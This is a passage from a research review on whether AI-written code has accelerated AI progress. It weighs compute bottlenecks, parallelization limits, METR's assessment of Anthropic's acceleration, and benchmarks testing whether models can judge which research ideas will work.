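Some economists have borrowed elasticities from other industries, such as about 0.7 for US manufacturing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, uses a range of such estimates to calculate how much unlimited labour could speed up AI research. With equal weights, the estimates give limits from 2 to 100 times as fast, and the manufacturing figure gives about 6. The note's author considers limits below 10 implausible and expects an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, which would make the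 limit at least 32.

He has good reasons to distrust the comparison with factories. The industrial estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, while automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude. A washing machine factory also has no equivalent of testing an idea on a model a thousandth of the size. But his lower limit is an informed guess, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour.

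The note also questions whether research needs near-frontier experiments. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but the note reports no sign of that. This is a strong objection to an elasticity near zero, where nothing can replace a missing experiment. It is a weaker objection to an elasticity of 0.7, because AI companies were hiring quickly and the extra staff may have partly made up for having fewer experiments.

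The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments predict results in large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. That fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If this pattern holds generally, faster engineers could quickly find many small improvements but would have to wait for more chips before they could find the important ones.

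### What researchers expected

In March 2024, Forethought asked five researchers who run experiments for a living to estimate how long a given amount of progress would take if their company had 30 AI copies of every colleague, each as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast. The scenario assumed that compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate, and that the company would have enough extra compute to run the copies.

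The table below converts their answers into speed-ups. The last three columns show how much they thought particular improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5–3× | 30% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3× | 1.5–2× | less than removing bugs | more than removing bugs |
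| 3 | 20× | 2–5× | 2–4× | 10× |
| 4 | 2.5–10× | 2–5× | 2–5× | "massively" |
| 5 | 3–10× | 5% | 10–15% | 15–20% |

Forethought summarizes the overall range of speed-ups as 2 to 20 times. With 900 times the labour, the equal-weights formula gives a twofold speed-up at an elasticity of 0.5 and a twentyfold one at about 0.93. All five researchers therefore roughly described labour and compute as complements, but they disagreed widely about how severely compute limits the speed-up.

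Removing bugs is the improvement closest to pure engineering. Only Researcher 1 clearly rated it above running smaller experiments, which requires judging what can be learned about a large model from a small one. The interviewees gave other reasons for not expecting anything like a 900-fold speed-up. One expected diminishing returns once the company had used up the easy improvements, and another said that collecting real-world data is slow in fields such as robotics.

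The estimates are weak evidence about the effect of faster coding alone, because the imagined copies also have human-level research taste. They are also the opinions of only five people, whom the interviewers found through professional contacts, and Forethought considers their views most representative of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

*Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) describes a second set of interviews from the same year, about tools that seemed more realistic at the time. All eight interviewees, who were researchers and engineers, expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging. Two expected AI agents to implement experiments from plain-language descriptions, which could automate half or more of their current work. Two expected only modest help, and one of the eight called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper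 bound. The other four expected better assistants but little full automation.

Owen also described two tasks to them: replacing one part of a model with a more efficient version and fixing a difficult bug in chip code. Six of the eight said that systems able to solve such tasks would significantly accelerate AI research. By Amdahl's law, however, automating the work that takes up half of a researcher's hours would at most double the output per researcher, even with no shortage of chips.

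The cautious forecasts of coding ability now look too low, since Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of the company's code. The concerns about compute have held up better. Three of the eight participants thought AI agents might need so much compute that laboratories would rather use it for experiments. Another doubted that automating the coding would help much with original work, because researchers learn which decisions an experiment involves by writing its code.

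Toner and colleagues report on a July 2025 workshop where people from leading AI companies, government, academia and civil society reached no consensus on whether AI progress would accelerate or plateau. Some expected each gain in productivity to speed up the next one until bottlenecks disappeared. In a less dramatic version of this view, AI automates more and more of the work, but each improvement yields too little to keep the acceleration going.

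Others expected an Amdahl's law pattern, in which tasks that remain slow, such as inventing new research programmes, limit overall progress. Another possibility was an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do yet. The bottlenecks they discussed were compute, tasks that are hard to automate, and the data needed to make AI useful in other fields. Toner and colleagues warn that early evidence may not settle the dispute, because all of these views are compatible with rapid automation of the easiest tasks. Until those tasks ran out, a laboratory's progress would look much the same whether it was heading for a plateau or an explosion.

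### Why haven't laboratories hired more engineers?

If routine engineering were holding back progress, the leading laboratories could have hired more programmers, since they have enormous budgets and many competent programmers would like to work for them. They spend heavily on chips instead, which suggests that another programmer adds less than the same money spent on compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that AI laboratories' total staff doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year. The laboratories were evidently short of both staff and chips. The staff estimates include salespeople and managers, so they don't show how many of the new employees did routine engineering.

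Hiring people is a poor guide to the value of AI labour. New employees take time to recruit and train, and each one adds coordination work. One researcher whom Forethought interviewed pointed out that adding engineers can slow a project's development, since they all have to review one another's code. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, notes that new copies of an AI system can start with the same knowledge and context and share code and experiment records immediately. They don't need years of education or an introduction to the company.

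Making programmers faster can also help more than adding programmers. A programmer who works ten times as fast can finish a ten-day task in one day, but ten programmers usually can't. Price matters too. A laboratory that rejects a programmer who costs $500,000 a year and adds $400,000 worth of progress might use a hundred AI agents that each cost $5,000 and add $20,000. The hiring argument therefore shows that a bit more human engineering wouldn't transform research, but it doesn't rule out a large gain from engineering that is far faster and cheaper.

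AI labour, though, runs on chips that could otherwise run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows that OpenAI considers AI coding valuable enough to devote much more of its research compute to it, but the starting share may have been tiny, so we can't tell from the figure how much compute for experiments the company now gives up.

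### Can labour move to work that needs little compute?

A company with plentiful labour can use some of it on work other than large training runs. Forethought's interviewees said that coding time often accounts for most of the cost of small experiments, so cheaper coding would let researchers run many more of them. One interviewee recommended improving prompts and scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out plans. The interviewee also said that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training for a particular purpose, takes so little compute that a shortage of talent limits it more than a shortage of chips does.

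Faster engineering could also help by improving data, especially if better data has been as important to past progress as Patel and Han's experiment suggests. Toner and colleagues describe an employee at a leading AI company who was using AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. One of Forethought's interviewees would have most of the AI workers work on hard problems, then train the next model on their collective results. This avoids some large experiments but still takes a lot of compute, both to run the workers and to train the next model.

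The rough note from Forethought presents these options as a reason for optimism. In a production function with a low elasticity of substitution, the scarcest input limits research progress. But if there are several independent ways to improve AI, progress needs only one that avoids the compute limit, and companies will move their labour to it.

Improvements of one kind eventually run out or lose their effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* shows this for a system with two necessary parts, each of which uses half the compute. If AI researchers make one part ten times as efficient, total use falls from 100 units to 55, and the system becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on that part alone can never make the system twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as fast. The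 paper therefore predicts growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever needs little compute to test, and progress then slows until AI can also improve the rest. Moving labour to work that needs little compute can give a large temporary boost, but lasting acceleration would require new kinds of such work to keep appearing.

### Limits on parallel work

Like a shortage of chips, difficulty coordinating work can limit how much research gains from extra labour. Two teams that make the same discovery contribute no more than one, so extra researchers help only if they can work on different problems and combine their results. Economic models usually assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, considers this implausible. He argues that the amount of useful research depends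 on whichever is scarcer: the researchers and their equipment, or the technology for dividing up and coordinating their work.

The first obstacle in AI research is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If a training run takes ten days and each design depends on the previous result, a team can complete only ten rounds in 100 days. With ten times as many chips, the team could run ten such series at once, but each would still have only ten rounds. Speeding up a series requires faster chips, smaller experiments or designs that let the team learn more from each run.

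Coordination is the other obstacle. A million AI researchers have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from the results and divide themselves sensibly among promising directions. Current AI systems are poorly suited to this because copies of a model tend to share the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

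Trammell still expects automated research to greatly accelerate innovation. If methods of coordination improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, coordination imposes no extra limit. If they improve more slowly, an explosion may arrive later, or growth may rise to a faster but steady rate. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, and finding the point where additional agents mostly duplicate work. He also treats better research taste, a term he takes from the AI Futures Model, as a way to accelerate research without adding researchers.

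### Why taste affects the compute limit differently

Once all of a laboratory's chips are in use, faster coding only lengthens the queue of experiments, but better research taste lets researchers get more out of each unit of compute. In a production function, faster coding can be represented as an addition to labor (L) and better taste as a multiplier on compute (K).

Most of the ways Whitfill and Wu suggest labour might replace compute also depend on taste. They mention better ideas, more careful experimental design and better selection of experiments, none of which follows from writing code faster. An elasticity estimated from a company's whole staff may therefore overstate how much compute extra coding could replace.

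Suppose the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 0.5, the two have equal weights, and better taste doubles what a laboratory learns from each unit of compute. Output then rises by 33% with the original amount of labour and by 83% with ten times as much, from 1.8 to 3.3. The maximum output possible with unlimited labour rises from 2 to 4. At an elasticity of 2, the same improvement in taste adds 46% with the original labour but only 21% with ten times as much, because the extra labour already makes up for much of the missing compute. Faster engineering therefore increases the percentage gain from better taste only if labour and compute are complements.

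## Has progress sped up where AI writes most of the code?

Estimates of how much progress should gain from faster engineering depend on numbers that nobody has measured well, so this section looks at what happened after AI began writing most of the code. At Anthropic the change took about fifteen months, so if slow engineering had been the main limit, much faster progress should already be visible. The effect of faster coding is hard to isolate because AI companies also bought more chips, hired more people and changed their training methods over the same period. Nearly all the figures also come from the companies themselves.

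### How much of the work has AI taken over?

In May 2026, by Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that staff merged into production, the shared code that the company runs. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code. The 80% figure is probably a little low, because Anthropic's tracking has gaps and automatic tools, not people, produced some of the remaining lines. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code as well.

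The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculates that if every piece of code requires a fixed amount of other work, such as planning and review, then by Amdahl's law an engineer could produce eight times as much only if she used to spend at least seven-eighths of her time coding. So either AI has sped up the other work too, or engineers now write more code for each decision they make. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his modelling assumptions.

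In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how their output with Claude Mythos Preview compared with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Such polls are hard to trust. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited its own research showing that people answer such questions poorly.

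In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make that code run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading this as a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

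Anthropic has also tried to measure who directs its research. According to a post from September 2026, Claude "led" less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic's own models did the rating. The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, points out that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's chart but completes none of them autonomously.

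That month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged this by its own measurements. By mid-August, its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

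The intern still needs a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work, and high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and monitoring runs have since grown notably. People still set the priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Both companies have therefore automated engineering far more than research taste, so they are a reasonable test of what engineering speed can do.

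### Capability growth at the frontier

The best publicly released models have not improved much faster. According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year.

A bigger change in pace came earlier, when the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI found that two separate trends best described three of its four measures of capability, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code then, so the acceleration came mostly from new training methods and from giving models more computing power to answer questions.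 The pace of progress can therefore double without AI doing the coding.

The evidence for Anthropic is better because the company let outsiders examine its internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent more than eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR.

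The estimate relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Part of the acceleration isn't visible to the public because the scores include three unreleased models that, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, are better than any the public has seen. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, based on the public models alone, one could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's earlier analysis fits that description. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a trend of about 13.6 points a year, which is roughly five months ahead of schedule, and the later but less capable Opus 4.7 scored only about one point above the trend.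 The unreleased models make a single jump a much less convincing explanation.

METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR offers for the drop to 1.4: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's warnings that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

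| Measure at Anthropic | Change | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | from a few percent to over 80%, February 2025 to May 2026 | Anthropic |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8×, 2024 to mid-2026 | Anthropic |
| Research that Claude "leads" | from under 1% to 26%, February to August 2026 | Anthropic's models |
| Staff output compared with working without AI | about 4× in March 2026, about 12× in October | the staff themselves |
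| Growth rate of the AECI | 1.9× since October 2025 | METR, from Anthropic's scores |

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the October staff figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. The figure is double what employees had said a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people answered them with little effort and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor.

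### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would have contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, less than a doubling on its own. This helps explain why Anthropic's statements and METR's headline seem to conflict. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a technical document Anthropic published with the model in September, reported no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, although according to Mowshowitz it put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. A later card, for Claude Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7, and including newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9.

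The exact speedup matters to Anthropic because it has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The confidence intervals are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

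METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but can't explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Extra spending on experiments could still be a cause, even if training compute is not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which Naam published in November, cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but they leave open how much came from AI. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's public improvement was catching up with the leading models, which may be easier than moving the frontier.

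Outsiders can't settle this question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to tell exactly how much. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If that is right, Anthropic got much of its speed-up while people still supplied the most important judgement.

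METR's assessment is the best available evidence that automated engineering has sped up progress, but the 80% figure is an informed guess. The assessment surprised people who follow the subject closely, such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Naam's reading of the charts

Naam thinks the benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimated from OpenAI's September data that its agents, working without human help, succeed at 80% of tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. July's results were close to the average for January to July. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a model scoring five ECI points higher can complete tasks roughly twice as long. By that rule, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol should have managed tasks of about four hours.

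His November essay uses newer data from OpenAI and the first comparable figures from Google. He now puts the 80% mark at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests from researchers and for faulty tools. He found that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

OpenAI describes its September data more favourably, saying that success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths. Both descriptions can be true. If agents' success on six-hour tasks rose from 30% to 50%, that would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't change the task length at which they succeed 80% of the time. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI says they increasingly hand over higher-level work, so a six-hour task from July may be harder than one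 from January, even though both would take a person equally long.

Naam's figures are good evidence that AI research is nowhere near running without people, but much weaker evidence against a doubling of speed. A researcher who corrects an agent twice during a six-hour task may still save most of a day, even though the task doesn't count as an unaided success. Anthropic's staff similarly told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly as an assistant.

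### The same pattern in ordinary software

Code has also become easier to produce outside AI companies. In July 2026, He et al. found that the number of pull requests per developer had doubled. A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase, so this still measures activity rather than the value of the result. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

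Developers of most ordinary software can find out whether a change works without a training run, so a shortage of chips for experiments can't be the main reason releases rose so much less than code. Something else must be limiting releases, such as review, testing, deciding what to build, or lack of demand. AI laboratories have most of these problems too. But downloads are a poor guide to what would happen there, because they depend on how much software people want, while an AI company can use every improvement that makes training cheaper.

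### Why hasn't progress kept up with the code?

A doubling of progress may be about what we should expect from faster engineering. By Amdahl's law, making coding eight times faster doubles the speed of a project if coding used to take 57% of the time. That share fits roughly with the accounts of researchers who said coding and debugging were the slow part of their work. But the eightfold figure is inflated, and the calculation ignores the limit on chips, so the effect of faster coding alone is probably smaller. The rest of the gain could be missing for several reasons, which would each produce different evidence.

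Compute is the obvious candidate for the main limit on progress. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's supply of compute had also grown significantly. On 7 August, in an unplanned change, OpenAI restricted where its Astra model could run. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. Researchers quickly found other uses for them, which offset about 85% of the decline. This hints that experiments were waiting for chips, although no company likes to leave expensive chips idle. METR, however, saw no evidence that experiment compute would be a significant bottleneck at Anthropic in the next twelve months. It isn't confident in that view, which changed several times during the assessment. If compute is the main limit, teams that work with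 small models should have sped up much more than teams whose ideas need large runs.

A laboratory may instead be short of judgement about which experiments to run. Anthropic says its employees now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue, and that human code review has become a bottleneck. If judgement is scarce, more chips would help only a little, because the company would use many of them on poor experiments. The share of experiments whose results make it into a final model would help distinguish the two shortages. A fall in that share as the number of experiments rises would indicate a shortage of judgement, while a steady share with experiments waiting for chips would indicate a shortage of compute. Neither company has published this figure.

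Some of the extra code may be less useful. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, which suggests that nobody had thought them important enough to spend four years of an engineer's time on. Similarly, one commenter on Kwa's analysis said that teams can test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. A laboratory could check this by measuring whether the code that changes how its models learn has also grown eightfold.

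The case for engineering speed would be stronger if the gap were due to a time lag. A method found in March may have to wait for the next big training run, and the public may not see the resulting model until months later. Anthropic's three unreleased models show that public scores can miss recent gains. If the delay is the main reason for the gap, progress should keep accelerating for a training cycle or two even if the coding tools stop improving, whereas there is no reason to expect this if the main reason is a shortage of compute or judgement.

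Finally, the problems may be getting harder. If each advance takes more work than the last, a laboratory has to become more productive to keep its old pace, and a steady ECI trend could hide a large contribution from AI. Tracking progress towards a fixed goal helps a little. In November OpenAI published a record of how its models' perplexity in pretraining (a measure of how badly they predict text) had improved over time, and Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196* that OpenAI urged other companies to do the same as a way of measuring the pace of development. Such a record can show whether methods are improving faster, but not how fast they would have improved without AI. To find that out, a laboratory would have to give similar projects and the same allowance of chips to teams with and without AI tools. Both groups would then face equally hard problems, so the difference in their results would directly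 measure how much AI speeds up research.

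## Can AI systems tell which research ideas will work?

Anthropic's employees produce more ideas than the company can pursue. An AI system that recognized the good ones in advance would save much of the compute that now goes into failed experiments. To test for this skill, researchers show a model ideas that others have proposed. Depending on the test, they compare its verdicts with the measured results of trying the ideas, with experts' preferences, or with how often later papers cited the ideas. Measured results show whether a model can predict success, while expert preferences show only whether it agrees with people who may be wrong.

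### Which of two methods will win?

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first large test that compares predictions about research ideas with measured outcomes. They collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers, such as two ways to get past a model's safety training, and had a language model describe each method without its results. The task was to predict which method did better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Students corrected or removed faulty pairs, leaving 1,585 for the test. Each pair includes at least one idea from after 1 June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

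Without extra training, GPT-4.1 picked the winner about 52% of the time, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 did little better. Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and added an agent that searches for related papers. Accuracy rose to 77%.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle human language, also judged 45 pairs of ideas, with five experts judging each pair. The majority was right on 48.9% of the pairs (22) and the system on 64.4% (29). Counting only whichever expert scored best on each topic raises the human result to 60% (27). The system is probably at least as good as experts at this task, but a lead of a few pairs is weak evidence that it is better. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, far less than they would before committing a month to a project.

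The most realistic part of the study used 35 unpublished ideas for prompting language models. An AI agent had written half of them and NLP experts the other half, and researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Wen and colleagues paired every idea with the baseline it had to beat. Excluding ties, the system picked the winner in 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The pairing is also a weakness because a rule that always chose the baseline would score well if most of the new ideas failed.

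Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that a small model can also learn to predict which of two research ideas will do better. They built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It reached 77.1% accuracy on the test pairs, against 61.1% for GPT-5. The table divides the results by how far apart the two methods' scores were.

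| Test pairs | Number | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (about 1 standard deviation apart) | 494 | 70.9% | 61.9% |
| Medium (about 2) | 284 | 85.6% | 61.3% |
| Easy (about 3) | 91 | 84.6% | 56.0% |
| Newer pairs from outside NLP | 705 | 45.7% | 46.0% |

The percentages are better than they look because both teams used a strict scoring rule. They showed each pair twice, with the order reversed, and gave credit only if the model chose the right idea both times. Under this rule, a model that guesses at random each time scores 25% on average, while one that picks the same idea both times but is no better than chance at picking the right one scores 50%. GPT-4.1's 52% is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have had some ability to pick the right idea but lost points when its answer changed with the order. The rule also makes Wen and colleagues' comparison slightly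 unfair to their system, since the experts answered each pair only once.

The fine-tuned model may have done worse on newer pairs because the fields and methods were unfamiliar to it, or because Mule and colleagues left near-ties in this set, which made many of the pairs harder. More encouragingly, when they tested one version of the small model on Wen and colleagues' pairs, none of which shared an idea with the training data, it got 67.5% right.

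Teaching a model to reason before it answers had mixed results. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on its own written reasoning, its accuracy was only about 48%. Mule and colleagues rewarded several versions of Qwen3 for reasoning their way to correct answers. These versions got 69–73% right on the main test, while the version that just names a winner got 77.1%. But the best of them beat that version on unfamiliar material, scoring 49.1% against 45.7% on the newer pairs and 67.5% against 63.4% on Wen and colleagues' pairs.

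The stated reasons were less reliable than the predictions. One version gradually stopped giving coherent reasons while still getting 72.7% right on the main test. The version that scored 67.5% on Wen and colleagues' pairs gave an idea's recency as the reason for some choices, although the descriptions contained no dates. A third version kept giving coherent explanations and got 71.4% right on the main test, but those explanations may not be the real basis for its predictions.

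### Experiments that nobody had run before

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can predict the results of machine learning experiments. The researchers wrote 500 questions and ran the experiments themselves, so that the models couldn't have already read the results. Each question describes an artificial dataset and three recipes for training a small neural network on it, and the task is to pick the best recipe. A recipe counts as best only if it wins across ten random starting points. The best models chose correctly about 76% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Ten machine learning researchers answered 50 questions each and averaged 51%, with a best score of 66%.

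Much of this skill is spotting bad settings. When the recipes differed only in the optimizer and its settings, the leading models got 85–87% right, often because one recipe adjusted the network too slowly to learn anything in the time available. When only the architecture differed, most of the leading models got 58–61%, and GPT-6 Astra got 38%. The best human got 65% on those questions. A simple statistical formula using 87 features of each question got 74.2%, but Ren and colleagues had fitted it to questions of the same type, while the language models saw no examples. Part of the skill can also be written down as rules. Giving GPT-4o 20 of them raised its accuracy from 53.2% to 67.6%.

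The models' choices depended little on the dataset. Ren and colleagues built pairs of questions with the same recipes but different datasets. Where the new dataset changed which recipe won, accuracy fell to 46–50%, and across all the pairs the models switched their choice only 6–23% of the time. This would be a serious weakness in real research if better data contributes as much to progress as Patel and Han's experiment suggests. But the artificial datasets are mostly mathematical functions and geometric patterns, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could choose good training text.

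*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) used a task closer to ordinary research, giving six models seven NLP papers from August and September 2026. For each paper, a model proposed five small follow-up experiments, once working alone and once as a team of several copies. It set a threshold for each experiment to pass, estimated the probability of passing, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked, so the results include failures that published papers usually leave out. Three models judged the results.

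A model's first choice was the most valuable of its five experiments in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. But choosing this way beat simply taking the experiment the model had written down first by only 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). This doesn't prove that the models lack taste, because a model may already use some judgement when it writes the list, putting its most promising idea first and leaving the later ranking little to add. The models' rankings mostly followed the order of writing, and their first choice was also the first experiment on the list in 47% of cases.

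Kanke scored the probability estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where passing counts as 1, failing counts as 0, and a lower score is better. The models scored 0.192, while a forecaster who always gave the average pass rate from the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the models could predict results to some extent. But a fresh copy of the same model did about as well after seeing only the paper and the five descriptions, so reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably improve the predictions.

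The study has no human baseline, unlike TasteVal, a benchmark that compares models' experiments with experts'. Models also supplied every label in the study, and those that rated an experiment's value were shown its result first.

### Do models agree with experts?

It can take years to find out whether a project in AI safety was worth doing, so Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, used experts' opinions as the answer key. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

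Baig and colleagues estimate expert accuracy at 77%, which is how often other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal. The models scored from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually give a score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model is barely distinguishable from chance.

Experts agree much less often on ordinary proposals. Before the discussions and without filtering, the researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time. Counting only strongly confident judgements after discussion raised this to 68%, and requiring a two-point gap raised it further. The 77% therefore applies to cases where somebody saw a clear difference. One researcher also supplied about 40% of the answers, so the models' scores partly measure how well they match that person's taste.

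Some of the models' mistakes look fixable. Each proposal answered a question about AI safety, and the models gave too much weight to how well it did so, even though the judges were instructed not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question. Swapping the order of two proposals could also change a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more reasoning, but other models didn't improve consistently, and extra reasoning made little difference in Ren and colleagues' tests.

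*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on a much larger set of expert judgements, taken from peer review. It contains 1,099 proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, with the results left out. Twelve models judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis, and the benchmark graded their answers against the reviewers' soundness scores. The models approved 91.8% of the proposals that reviewers rated strong, but also 74.0% of those rated weak.

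Under a stricter prompt to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, the models approved only 19.9% of the weak proposals, but their approval of strong ones also fell, to 36.2%, and GPT-5.4 rejected everything. The gap in approval rates was about 18 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and 16 with the strict one. The stricter prompt made the models more demanding but no better at telling good proposals from bad.

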